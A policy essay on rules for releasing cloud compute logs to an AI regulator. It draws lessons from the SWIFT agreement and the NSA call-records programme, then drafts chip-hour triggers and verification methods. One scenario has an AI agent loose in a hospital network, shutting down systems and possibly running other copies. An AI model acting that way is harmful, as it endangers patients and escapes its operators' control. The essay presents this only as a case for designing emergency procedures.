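A custodian of compute records should not transfer them to a regulator in bulk, as SWIFT does with the Treasury. The Treasury wants years of messages because a customer who seems unremarkable now may later become a suspect. A custodian could keep years of records itself and search them when a regulator has grounds. The drawback is that the custodian would learn whom the regulator suspects. It could limit that knowledge to a few security-cleared staff, and it should not tell the compute provider, which might warn its customer.

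The second gate is the part most worth copying, but overseers should step in earlier. Treasury analysts ran about 828 searches a month, or roughly 40 per working day. A compute regulator would probably run far fewer, because there are few large developers to ask about, so overseers could approve each search before any results appeared, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The automatic limit on results is also worth copying, but it should count customers instead of entries. One company's log may contain millions of entries, while a search that returns 30 companies is probably too broad to be based on a specific suspicion.

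Requiring prior suspicion works for investigating an incident, where the investigator can name an account or a model, but not for enforcing a compute threshold. A regulator looking for unreported training runs doesn't yet know whom to suspect, so it has to search every customer's totals, which Article 5 would forbid as computer filtering. The custodian would need a separate rule for such searches, such as one allowing a fixed query that overseers approve in advance.

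Whoever checks the requests should not benefit from the answers, which rules out a safety agency that would receive the same leads. The checker should see the analysis behind each request, with changes marked, and confirm that the custodian has received the identical text. SWIFT's legal protection is also worth copying. Once SWIFT has supplied the data under the agreement, EU law treats it as having met its obligations on the transfer. A compute provider with similar protection would have less reason to fear lawsuits from its customers.

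Companies could also do more to enforce the rule than bank customers can. The custodian could notify a company some months after a search, unless an overseer agreed to a longer delay, and the company could then challenge the search. Notice matters most when a regulator uses the records only as leads, because the company might otherwise never learn why an investigation began. A fixed limit on keeping results that produce no useful lead, like the 30 days in the earlier table of tiers, would close the gap that the agreement leaves for extracted messages. The rule should also cover every copy of a record, in whatever country it is stored, because large providers run data centres in many countries and could receive a direct order in any of them.

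The EU and the United States can each suspend the agreement if the other breaks it. It renews automatically every year unless one side gives six months' notice, whether or not a review has been completed. A release rule for compute records could instead make the regulator's access lapse unless independent reviewers have published a report within a set period.

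## Why did the release rule for US telephone records break down?

In 2015 the US Congress tried a different arrangement from the SWIFT agreement. Telephone companies would keep their customers' call records, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, would receive only those within two steps of a number that a court had approved. This is closer to what a compute custodian would do, because the records stay with the companies until a release trigger, in this case the court's approval, allows some to be released. The programme began in November 2015. By mid-2019 the NSA had twice deleted almost everything it had received and was dismantling the system.

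The earlier programme was far broader. From 2006, secret orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court made some telephone companies hand over virtually all their call records every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed this in 2013, and the USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the programme. Under the Act, a call record could include the phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and the codes that identify a handset or SIM card, but not what anyone said, the phone's location, or a customer's name, address or financial details.

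### One request, from application to second step

The NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) explains the procedure with invented phone numbers. In its example, an analyst learns that a suspected terrorist uses (202) 555-1234. The NSA's lawyers review the evidence, and the FBI applies to the court through the Justice Department. The court approves the number if the call records are relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation and there is "reasonable, articulable suspicion" (based on stated facts) that the number is linked to international terrorism. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the number before the application is made, generally within seven days.

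The NSA then searches records it already holds and finds that the suspect has called (301) 555-4321. That number is one step, or "hop", from the suspect. The NSA sends both numbers to the telephone companies, which return the records containing either number. One record shows the 301 number calling (410) 555-5678, which is two hops from the suspect. The NSA may not go on to request the 410 number's other calls.

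An order lasted up to 180 days, and the software repeated the search throughout. If one company's records revealed a new direct contact of the suspect, the software sent that number to the other companies without an analyst looking at it first.

Landau and Lubin (2020), in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*, estimated how many records one order could produce. For their higher estimate, they assumed that the suspect has 50 contacts and that everyone makes or receives 80 calls and texts a day. They also assumed that each person has four identifiers, such as a phone number and a SIM code.

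first step = 4 identifiers × 80 calls and texts × 180 days = 57,600 records

second step = 50 contacts × 4 identifiers × 80 calls and texts × 180 days × 2 companies = 5,760,000 records

Many of these records are duplicates. Searches on different identifiers can return the same call, both callers' phone companies may hold a record of it, and the NSA counted every copy. Without duplicates, the second step covers 720,000 calls and texts, which is still 99% of the records. Many of the people in them have never contacted the suspect.

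The actual average per order was lower than this in 2016 but much higher in 2017 and 2018. The yearly figures below come from Landau and Lubin and from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Program* (2020).

| Year | Court orders | Targets | Records received, with duplicates | Average per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151 million | 3.8 million |
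| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434 million | 31 million |

The 2018 records contained more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.8 million per target, far more than anyone's social circle would include. Landau and Lubin suspect that telemarketers were the cause. A sales call to a target makes the telemarketer a direct contact, and everyone else the telemarketer calls is then two steps away. The older programme kept a list of telemarketers' numbers to block, but these numbers change often, and some may not be recognisable until the second step.

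### False entries that looked normal

When records arrived, the NSA's software checked that they were plausible, for instance that a date field held a date, that a phone number had the right number of digits and that the code for the court order was valid. These checks caught some faults, such as when a company once sent records three days after an order had expired, and the software kept them from analysts. But the software could not verify that a call had taken place as the record described.

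According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one company's system had been putting wrong numbers in the field for the person receiving the call. The entries looked like ordinary data, so the NSA's software accepted them and requested call records for those wrong numbers too. Another company had produced inaccurate records for two years. Four applications to the court had relied on some of these records, and the NSA had to recall an intelligence report based on them. When the NSA searched for similar problems elsewhere, it found more, including fields that a company's system had overwritten with unrelated data.

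By May 2018 neither the companies nor the NSA could identify all the affected records, so the NSA began deleting everything it had received under the Act, except records it had used in intelligence reports. It announced that, because of the irregularities, companies had sent it some records it was not authorised to receive. Later that year the NSA noticed faulty data from another company and could not fix the problem. It let its last court order expire in early 2019, then deleted the newer records as well.

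Officials blacked out the technical causes in the public version of the board's report. Landau and Lubin offer an explanation based on how mobile networks handle travellers. Suppose Bob, in the United States, calls Alice, who has a New York number but is visiting Paris. The New York network requests routing information from the Paris network, which sends back a temporary number created for this call. The New York network must use that number within ten seconds. The temporary number has the same format as an ordinary phone number, and the New York network's record of the call may list it, Alice's real number or both. If the record lists only the temporary number, software looking for Alice's contacts will search for the wrong number.

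This fits the account that the NSA's civil liberties officer, Rebecca Richards, gave Landau and Lubin, in which a faulty record looked fine "on its face" and only comparison with other records revealed the problem. It also fits the wrong numbers in the receiving field. But it is still an inference, and it does not explain the overwritten fields.

### What the programme produced

The programme cost at least $100 million and contributed to 15 intelligence reports in four years. The NSA told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a programme of that length and cost. The FBI already had the information in 11 of the 15 reports and had obtained the information in two more by other legal means. After one of the remaining two, agents vetted a person and took no further action. The other gave them new information about a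 known phone number, and they opened an investigation.

The programme produced little of value, only partly because its data was poor. Terrorists had moved to encrypted messaging apps, which the programme did not cover, and the FBI could get a suspect's direct contacts with an ordinary subpoena. When the NSA suspended the programme, it cited the low value and the cost as well as the problems with the data. Landau and Lubin think the programme very likely ended because it was no longer useful enough. The false entries therefore explain the 2018 deletion better than the 2019 suspension, since the NSA might have kept repairing the programme if it had badly needed it.

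### Abuse, a bad rule or bad records?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no sign of deliberate abuse and no case in which officials knowingly sought records the law prohibited. Much of its evidence came from the NSA's own briefings and incident reports, which weakens the finding somewhat, but the agency's conduct supports it. The NSA notified the court of about a dozen problems and declined to use some records that the Justice Department believed it could lawfully use.

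The rule's wording was partly at fault, though clearer wording would not have stopped a company's software from overwriting a field. The Act let the NSA request a second set of records using "session-identifying information" from the first set, but did not define the phrase. Calls can pass through intermediaries, so it was unclear which numbers counted as a step, or hop, and therefore which records the NSA was entitled to. Two board members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, complained that the law left open the question "What's a hop?"

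The rule seems to have broken down mainly because the records were faulty. Adam Klein, the board's chairman, traced most of the incidents to billing systems that the phone companies had designed for their own business needs. A record that lists a temporary number is good enough for billing if the right customer is still charged the right amount. The NSA had acknowledged in 2016 that it "plays no role in ensuring" that the companies' records were accurate. It relied on their "policies, practices, and incentives", and concluded that the programme met its standard for data quality. That was a mistake, because the companies had an incentive to bill customers correctly but not to keep records accurate enough for mapping contacts.

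The system's design made the errors worse. In an ordinary one-step request, an FBI agent reads the results before asking for more, and may notice that a number makes no sense. The NSA's software made the next request automatically. The Act allowed this but did not specify how the NSA should build its system, so the NSA could have had a person review the numbers between the two steps.

### False entries in compute logs

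Compute providers also keep logs largely for billing, and their formats differ. One provider may count the hours a customer reserved, while another counts the hours the chips were busy. Some may count chips and others whole machines, which often contain eight chips. The user field may hold a temporary access key that the provider issued for a single job, much like Alice's number in Paris.

Suppose a release rule lets a regulator see a customer's entries once the customer's training run passes 10^26 FLOP. A customer uses 10 million H100 chip-hours, which at 40% of peak performance comes to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. The provider logs usage in chip-hours, but the custodian's software treats the figures as machine-hours and multiplies them by eight, the number of chips in each machine. The run now appears to exceed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator receives records that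 the rule was meant to keep private, even though the software applied the threshold as written. The opposite mistake, treating machine-hours as chip-hours, would hide a run that the regulator ought to see.

A rule that follows links between accounts could repeat the telemarketer problem. If a suspect company rents compute through a reseller, a search of every account the reseller pays for might return thousands of unrelated customers. A limit on the number of customers in any result, similar to the cap on SWIFT searches, would block such a result before anyone read the entries.

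The telephone case applies only partly to compute records. There are so few large developers that staff could examine each case before a release. But a provider that develops AI might want some entries to be wrong. The tests below are designed to catch honest mistakes, and catching deliberate errors would also require technical checks on the logs.

| Test before release | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|
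| The provider documents each field, including its unit and whom or what the user field identifies | Machine-hours read as chip-hours, or a temporary key read as a customer |
| The custodian rents chips, runs jobs of known size and looks for them in the log | Software that miscounts, drops or overwrites entries |
| Staff compare totals with the site's capacity | Impossible figures, such as more than 240,000 chip-hours in a day from 10,000 chips |
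| Staff compare the entries that fired the trigger with a separate record, such as the customer's own log | A false entry that looks normal |
| A person reviews the results before the search moves to linked accounts | A wrong account or a reseller that would pull in unrelated customers |
| Each entry carries its source, date and software version | A fault that would otherwise force the custodian to discard everything |

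The comparison with a separate record matters most, because that is how the NSA found errors its format checks had missed. Invoices are a poor choice for the separate record, since they may come from the same faulty system as the log. Random samples would help find widespread faults but could easily miss rare ones. If one entry in 200 is wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, and staff would need to check about 600 entries for a 95% chance of finding an error. Staff should therefore check every entry behind a trigger, however good the rest of the log looks.

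If a test fails, the custodian should hold back the affected records until the provider corrects them. Holding records back would give a company under investigation a reason to keep a messy log, so the release rule needs a deadline for repairs and a penalty for missing it. Some errors will still surface after a release, so the custodian should keep a list of who received each entry. If an entry turns out to be false, the custodian can then tell the regulator to withdraw any finding based on it and tell the company what happened.

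## How could a release trigger for compute records be written?

A release rule needs ten parts besides the release trigger, which is the most contentious. Gaps in the other parts have caused trouble elsewhere. The SWIFT agreement sets no final date for deleting messages that an analyst has opened, and the US telephone law did not define the term that determined how far a search could reach. The right-hand column of the table below gives invented examples of wording too loose to apply consistently.

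| Part of the rule | Question it has to settle | Wording that leaves too much open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | What has to happen before any record leaves the custodian? | "A model of concern" |
| Standard of evidence | How sure must the decision-maker be that it happened? | "Where appropriate" |
| Who may ask | Which office, and which people in it? | "Competent authorities" |
| Who decides | Who can refuse? | "The custodian, in consultation with the regulator" |
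| Fields released | Which fields, for which dates? | "Relevant records" |
| Recipient | Who may open the file? | "The government" |
| Purpose | What may the recipient use it for? | "AI safety" |
| Retention | When must the recipient delete it? | "As long as necessary" |
| Notice | When does the company find out? | "In due course" |
| Appeal | Who can overturn the decision, and before or after the release? | "Existing remedies apply" |
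| Expiry | When does the rule lapse? | No date |

The parts depend on each other. A low standard of evidence may be acceptable if the regulator receives only a name and a total, but not if it receives every entry for a year. A precise trigger also protects very little if the regulator can then ask for anything it considers relevant.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
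|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | A customer's training uses more than a set amount of compute | Software | Size is only a rough guide to danger |
| Reported incident | A developer reports that its model broke into another company's network | Staff, using a written definition of harm | Nothing happens until someone reports it |
| Mismatch | A customer declares 40 million chip-hours and the meter shows 72 million | Software flags it and staff investigate | Honest companies count in different ways |
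| Reasoned request | A regulator explains in writing why it suspects one company | The custodian and an overseer | Everything depends on who reads the request |
| Court order | A judge approves the release of one account's entries | A judge | Slow, and the judge may hear only one side |

A size threshold suits routine enforcement because software can apply it to every customer without anyone first having to suspect a particular company. But Lu points out that policymakers have to choose between what is easy to measure and what is most closely linked to risk. The size of a training run is easy to measure, but a very large run may produce a harmless model and a small run may produce a harmful one.

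Incident triggers are tied more closely to actual harm, but they depend on companies reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting that law into practice, lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California has to make early. If every report triggered the release of the compute log, companies would have a reason to report as little as possible. An incident trigger should therefore require a defined level of harm and release only the entries for the accounts and dates involved.

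For the mismatch trigger, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers what they intend to run, check the answers with software that classifies workloads, and follow up the doubtful cases. The follow-up matters because undeclared training runs are probably rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which five are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag about 55 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. A mismatch should therefore prompt a question to the customer, and the custodian should release records only if the answer doesn't explain the mismatch.

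Europol has approved every SWIFT request it has checked, while the coordinators under the Digital Services Act had approved no researcher's request almost a year after their portal opened. Both systems require applicants to show why the data are necessary, so the wording of the rules probably explains little of the difference. Europol receives leads from the data when it approves a request, whereas a coordinator gains nothing by approving one and may face objections from the platform. A rule that relies on reasoned requests therefore needs a deadline for decisions and a decision-maker who doesn't benefit from either answer.

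Court orders are the most independent check on a search for a named target. CDT (2024), a US civil liberties group, argued that a US proposal to make cloud companies report on foreign customers ignored the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before demanding such information. A subpoena is the easiest of the three to get and often needs no judge's approval, so meeting this objection might not have protected customers much. The Act also covers only companies that provide communication or computing services, and an independent custodian may not be one. Moving records from a provider to a custodian could therefore remove a legal protection that the release rule would have to restore.

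### One training run, two answers

Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and the law covers runs above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training.

chip-hours = 30,000 × 100 × 24 = 72 million

FLOP at peak speed = 72 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26

No training run operates at peak speed the whole time, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and stop when a machine fails. The share of peak speed they reach is called utilisation, and here it determines whether the law applies.

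| Utilisation | FLOP | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 | Below |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the line |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 | Above |

The provider's invoice does not show which side of the line the company falls on, because renting the same chips for the same period at the same price could put it on either side. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies hours by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which uses measurements from the chips. Providers already have the data for the theoretical estimate, but only some measure how busy each chip was.

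Even experts' estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the H100. The difference matters little in a research paper, but a release rule that did not state the peak speed would let companies choose the figure that suited them best.

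Utilisation has two common definitions. One counts only the operations that the training method needs, while the other also counts calculations that the chips repeat because storing the first result would have taken too much memory. The two figures can differ by several percentage points, so a rule based on FLOP has to specify which operations count.

### Counting chip-hours instead

A chip-hour trigger avoids the argument over utilisation because the custodian can read the figure from a meter. To be sure of catching every 16-bit run above 10^26 FLOP, the custodian would set the trigger at the number of hours that chips would need at peak speed:

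10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million H100-hours

This also gives early warning. The 30,000-chip run would pass 28 million hours on day 39. Even at 50% utilisation, it would not pass 10^26 FLOP until day 78, so the custodian would have more than five weeks to ask the company what it was doing.

Such a low trigger, however, catches many runs that the law does not cover. At 30% utilisation, 28 million hours come to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Raising the trigger reduces these false alarms but misses some runs that the law does cover. At 70 million hours, which matches the threshold at 40% utilisation, a run at 50% could reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without setting off the trigger. Because missing a run is worse than asking an unnecessary question, the lower figure is better, provided that passing it leads to a question before any records are released.

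The amount of computation in a chip-hour also varies by chip. Nvidia's newer B200 peaks at about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one B200-hour is worth about 2.3 H100-hours. If the rule counted them equally, a company could do more than twice as much work before reaching the trigger by buying newer chips. The custodian would need a public table for converting chip-hours to a common unit, like the H100-equivalent hours in Dean and Larsen's design, and would have to add each new chip to the table.

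The number format used in training affects the figures in the table. An H100 can perform nearly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for part of their training. At full utilisation, such a run could pass 10^26 FLOP after 14 million hours. A 28-million-hour trigger would still cover it unless utilisation exceeded 50%.

Most importantly, chip-hours do not distinguish between training a model and serving customers. Over 180 days, 28 million hours is only about 6,500 chips running continuously, and a company could easily use that many for inference. The trigger therefore has to exclude inference by relying on the "kind of work" field, which companies fill in or providers infer. Someone still has to check what the compute was for, because the meter only measures how much a customer used.

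Customers may also spread their work across several providers. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, since a provider that sees only part of a run may still notice an unusually high rate.

### A trigger based on "potential capabilities"

In January 2024 the US government proposed a trigger based on what a model might be able to do. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. It would also have required them to make their foreign resellers report such transactions.

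Most of the proposal was precise. It gave a provider 15 days to file a report and another 15 to answer follow-up questions or correct a mistake. The report had to include the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and the run's estimated number of operations, dates and chip model. It also had to describe how the customer protected its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and list certain security incidents from the previous four years.

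The trigger was much vaguer. A model would qualify if it met technical conditions that the Department planned to publish later, so companies had to comment on the proposal without knowing how many models it covered. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled* that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

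The standard of evidence was "knowledge", a term from US export law that includes awareness of a high probability. It also covers wilful blindness, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*. This standard is sensible for a fact such as who owns a company, but it is harder to apply to a prediction about a model that does not exist yet.

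Lu objects that the proposal required subjective judgements. A provider would have had to work out what a customer's model was for, which of its possible uses were malicious and whether the model was capable of them. The provider often could not have read the customer's encrypted data to find out. A duty to report these judgements would also have a weaker legal basis than a duty to report usage figures.

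The proposal's text partly answers this objection. If the Department had published a simple compute figure as its technical condition, providers could have applied it without judging anyone's intentions. But the proposal contained no such figure, and one of the Department's own examples required this kind of judgement, because a provider had to report a run already under way when new insights into the model's capabilities suggested that it would qualify. Lu is right that a provider could not have applied the trigger reliably as written.

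The penalties would have made the effects of this vagueness worse. Civil fines could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. A cautious provider would have reported every doubtful customer, and the government would have received far more records than it needed.

Several other parts of a complete rule were weak or missing. After any report, the Department could ask for more information about "activities or risks" that raised national security concerns, so there was almost no limit on which fields it could request. Providers had to keep customers' identity records for at least two years after an account closed, but the reporting section set no date by which the government had to delete what it received. If the Department banned or restricted foreign accounts, however, the measure would lapse after 365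 days unless the Department published a notice explaining why it was still necessary. The same clause would have worked well for the reports.

In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that required the reports on AI training, and the proposed rule was still not final that March. The customer identity checks were based on a separate 2021 order from Trump's first term, so a later version of the rule could revive them without the AI trigger.

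### The thresholds in force, and why they age

The EU and California both use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but not to trigger the release of records. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that do.

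SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. This total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, as well as the original training run. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Singer and colleagues, it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

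The 30,000-chip run would exceed the EU's threshold at any utilisation above 4%, so there would be nothing to dispute, but it would exceed California's only if utilisation were above 39%. A threshold is easiest to enforce when few runs come within a factor of two of it, but regulators cannot control how many do, and developers may aim to finish just below it.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated in two opposite ways. First, they become too high as developers find more efficient training methods and need less compute for a model of the same ability. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take a quarter of that in 2027 and fall below California's threshold, even though models of that ability once worried lawmakers.

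Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. As capacity grows, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP meant for a few exceptional projects starts to cover routine ones. The same threshold can therefore miss dangerous small models and catch harmless large ones, and raising or lowering it would fix only one of these problems.

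Thresholds can also become outdated as the way developers build models changes. Developers now improve models substantially after the main training run, and they may spread that work over many smaller jobs. California helps address this by counting the compute used for later changes, but someone then has to decide which jobs belong to the same model.

Political changes can end a threshold sooner than technical changes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Four months later BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew most of the rule, including the controls on model weights.

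The replacement measures capacity instead of operations. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the line is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. For one chip, this measure multiplies peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number:

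one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An inspector can check capacity before any training begins, without having to estimate utilisation. But 760 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform slightly less than 10^25 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. A release trigger set at 760 H100s would therefore open the records of a great many small customers. That may be acceptable for a licence covering customers from particular countries, but not for a rule that applies to everyone.

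A trigger could also add up capacity across sites that work together, as the November rule does for "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and whether to separate the compute that serves the restricted customers. Companies will reorganise around any definition of linked sites, so a custodian should count capacity by customer and treat companies under common control as one.

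### A model rule

The draft below is for a regulator that wants to find large training runs that a developer failed to report. It assumes the law already requires developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The numbers in the draft are judgements, except for the 28 million hours calculated above.

| Part | Wording | Applied by |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | In any 180 days, a customer uses more than 28 million H100-equivalent hours on work other than inference, and the regulator has no report from it of a run above 10^26 FLOP. | Software, once staff have decided which accounts belong to one customer and checked the kind of work |
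| Standard of evidence | A second record confirms the hours, and it is more likely than not that training one model took more than 10^26 operations. Repeated operations count. If the customer gives no utilisation figure, the custodian assumes 40%. | Judgement |
| Who may ask | The AI regulator, through officers on a list that the custodian holds. It may ask for this check every month. | Software |
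| Who decides | A release officer at the custodian, with an overseer's written agreement. Neither may have worked for the regulator or an AI company in the past two years. | Judgement |
| Fields released | The customer's name and, for the jobs concerned, the chip type, chip-hours and dates. | Software |
| Recipient | The enforcement team handling the case, which may not pass the records on. | Software controls who opens the file; auditors check what happens next |
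| Purpose | Deciding whether the customer broke its duty to report the run. | Judgement |
| Retention | The regulator deletes the records after 30 days if it opens no case, and otherwise when the last appeal ends. | Software sets the date; staff confirm that no copies remain |
| Notice | The custodian tells the customer when the trigger fires and allows 10 working days for a reply. An overseer may delay this by up to 90 days to protect an investigation. | Software sends the notice; an overseer judges any delay |
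| Appeal | The customer may appeal to a tribunal within 10 working days of the decision. The custodian keeps the records until that time has passed and, if there is an appeal, until the tribunal rules, which it must do within 30 days. | Judgement |
| Expiry | The figure of 28 million hours lapses after one year and the whole rule after three. | Software |
| Emergency | If serious harm to people or essential services is under way or imminent, a listed officer may ask for three days of entries for one account. Two of the custodian's duty officers decide, and an overseer reviews the release within 24 hours. | Judgement |

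The rule requires notice to the company before the release because the custodian already holds the log, so the company cannot delete it once warned. The company could still destroy its own copies or its model, so an overseer can delay the notice. If the custodian releases records during the delay, the company can appeal only afterwards, and the tribunal would need the power to order the regulator to delete the records and drop any finding based on them.

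Software can apply the clauses that compare a number with a limit, a name with a list or a date with a calendar. It can also match a declared purpose with a permitted one, as it does with the codes for genetic data, but it cannot determine whether the declaration is true. People have to judge common ownership, the nature of the work, the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of an emergency.

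This division should keep the burden manageable. Software would check thousands of customers each month, and staff would examine only the few that passed 28 million hours. Many of those would be false alarms. A developer might have used 30 million hours on hundreds of small experiments. It could reply with a list of its largest jobs, and the custodian could check the list against the log without sending the regulator anything.

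### A clear case, a borderline case and an emergency

In a clear case, a developer runs a single training job on 60,000 H100s for 120 days and files no report. The job uses 173 million chip-hours, so it passes 10^26 FLOP at any utilisation above 16%. The provider's and developer's logs show the same hours. The developer replies that it considered the model a research prototype. The regulator may want to take that into account, but it does not affect the release. The release officer and the overseer agree, and the regulator receives the developer's name, the chip type, the hours and the dates. It does not learn the model's name or how the developer trained it.

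The run on 30,000 chips for 100 days is borderline. The developer reports a utilisation of 37%, which would put the run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. The provider's measurements suggest 41%, or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, just above it. Staff find that the developer left out calculations that its chips had repeated to save memory. Those calculations count under the rule, so the higher figure applies.

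The provider's measurements might still be wrong by 5% in either direction, which gives a range from just under 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^26. Most of that range is above the threshold, so the custodian releases the records under the "more likely than not" standard. If the rule had required clear and convincing evidence, the custodian would probably have to refuse. The lower standard is reasonable here because the regulator receives only four fields and still has to prove its case, but it would not be reasonable for opening a customer's code or messages.

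The case is harder if the developer trained for 60 days, stopped, altered the model and continued for another 40. If the two versions count as separate models, neither comes near the threshold, but if they count as one, the total is the same as before. California's approach of counting later changes suggests treating them as one model, because the developer built the second version on the first. But a developer might keep only a small part of the earlier model, and no formula will settle every such case. The custodian should publish its reasons for each decision, without naming the company, so that other developers know how the rule applies.

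As an example of an emergency, suppose a hospital's security team discovers on a Friday night that an AI agent is moving through the hospital's network and shutting down systems. The team traces the agent to machines at a compute provider, and the regulator wants to know who is renting them and whether the same customer is running other copies. The ordinary trigger would not help, because the account may have used only a few hundred chip-hours and the notice period alone is two weeks.

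A listed officer sends the custodian a short written statement of the harm and the address of the machines. The duty officers call back on a number they already hold, in case someone is impersonating an official. They identify the account and release three days of its entries, which show who the customer is, which chips it is using and when each job started. They release no messages, code or data, for which the regulator would still need a warrant. The overseer reviews the decision by Saturday night, and the customer receives notice within 30 days unless the overseer extends that period.

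If the overseer finds that the harm was not serious or that the request concerned the wrong account, the regulator must delete the entries and may not use them as evidence or as a lead. The officer will already have read them, so the limits on the original release matter more than the review. The regulator cannot renew an emergency release. If the entries point to a second account, the officer must make a new statement about that account. Entries older than three days require a reasoned request.

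The provider can disconnect the machines without releasing any records, and in many emergencies that will be the fastest way to stop the harm. The officer's statement should therefore explain why disconnecting them is not enough, for example because other copies of the agent may be running under the same account.

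## How could outsiders check that a release followed the rule?

In the hospital case, the custodian would report that it had released three days of entries for one account. The entries might be false, which could lead the regulator to pursue the wrong customer. Checking them takes engineers with access to the data centre. Even if the entries are true, the custodian might have released thirty days of them, or given them to someone the rule doesn't allow. Someone with access to the custodian's files would have to check that.

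### Compute accounting

The tests suggested by the US telephone case would catch honest mistakes, but a developer that wants to hide a training run is harder to catch. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checkers must confirm both that declared work was what the company claims and that nobody did undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

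*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to find undeclared work in known data centres. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, checkers confirm the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − declared work − recorded idle time and repairs

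Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The company declares 64 million hours of work and 5 million hours of idle time and repairs, leaving 3 million unexplained. At peak speed, 3 million hours produce 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so a reportable run could not fit in that gap. But if the same gap appears every month, the total passes 28 million hours in the tenth month, which could be enough for a reportable run. The custodian therefore has to keep a running total, and it should tolerate a smaller percentage gap at a large site than at a small one, because the same percentage represents more chip-hours there.

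A company could also hide work by recording busy chips as idle. Power meters help detect this because idle chips draw much less electricity. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

The calculation also depends on the number of chips. Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. To account for chips at hidden sites, they recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, whereas a developer may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. A custodian could compare manufacturers' delivery lists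 with the counts at known sites and ask about any missing chips.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The totals can add up even when the descriptions are false. If a company records 10 million hours of training as inference, the total stays the same, so compute accounting can't reveal the mislabeling. A checker would have to repeat some of the computation to see whether it matches the description.

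Developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training. A checker can load one snapshot, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. Ansari traces this idea to a method called proof-of-learning. For inference, the checker can resend the same requests to the same model and compare the new replies with the originals. In both cases, the rerun should also take about the number of chip-hours in the log.

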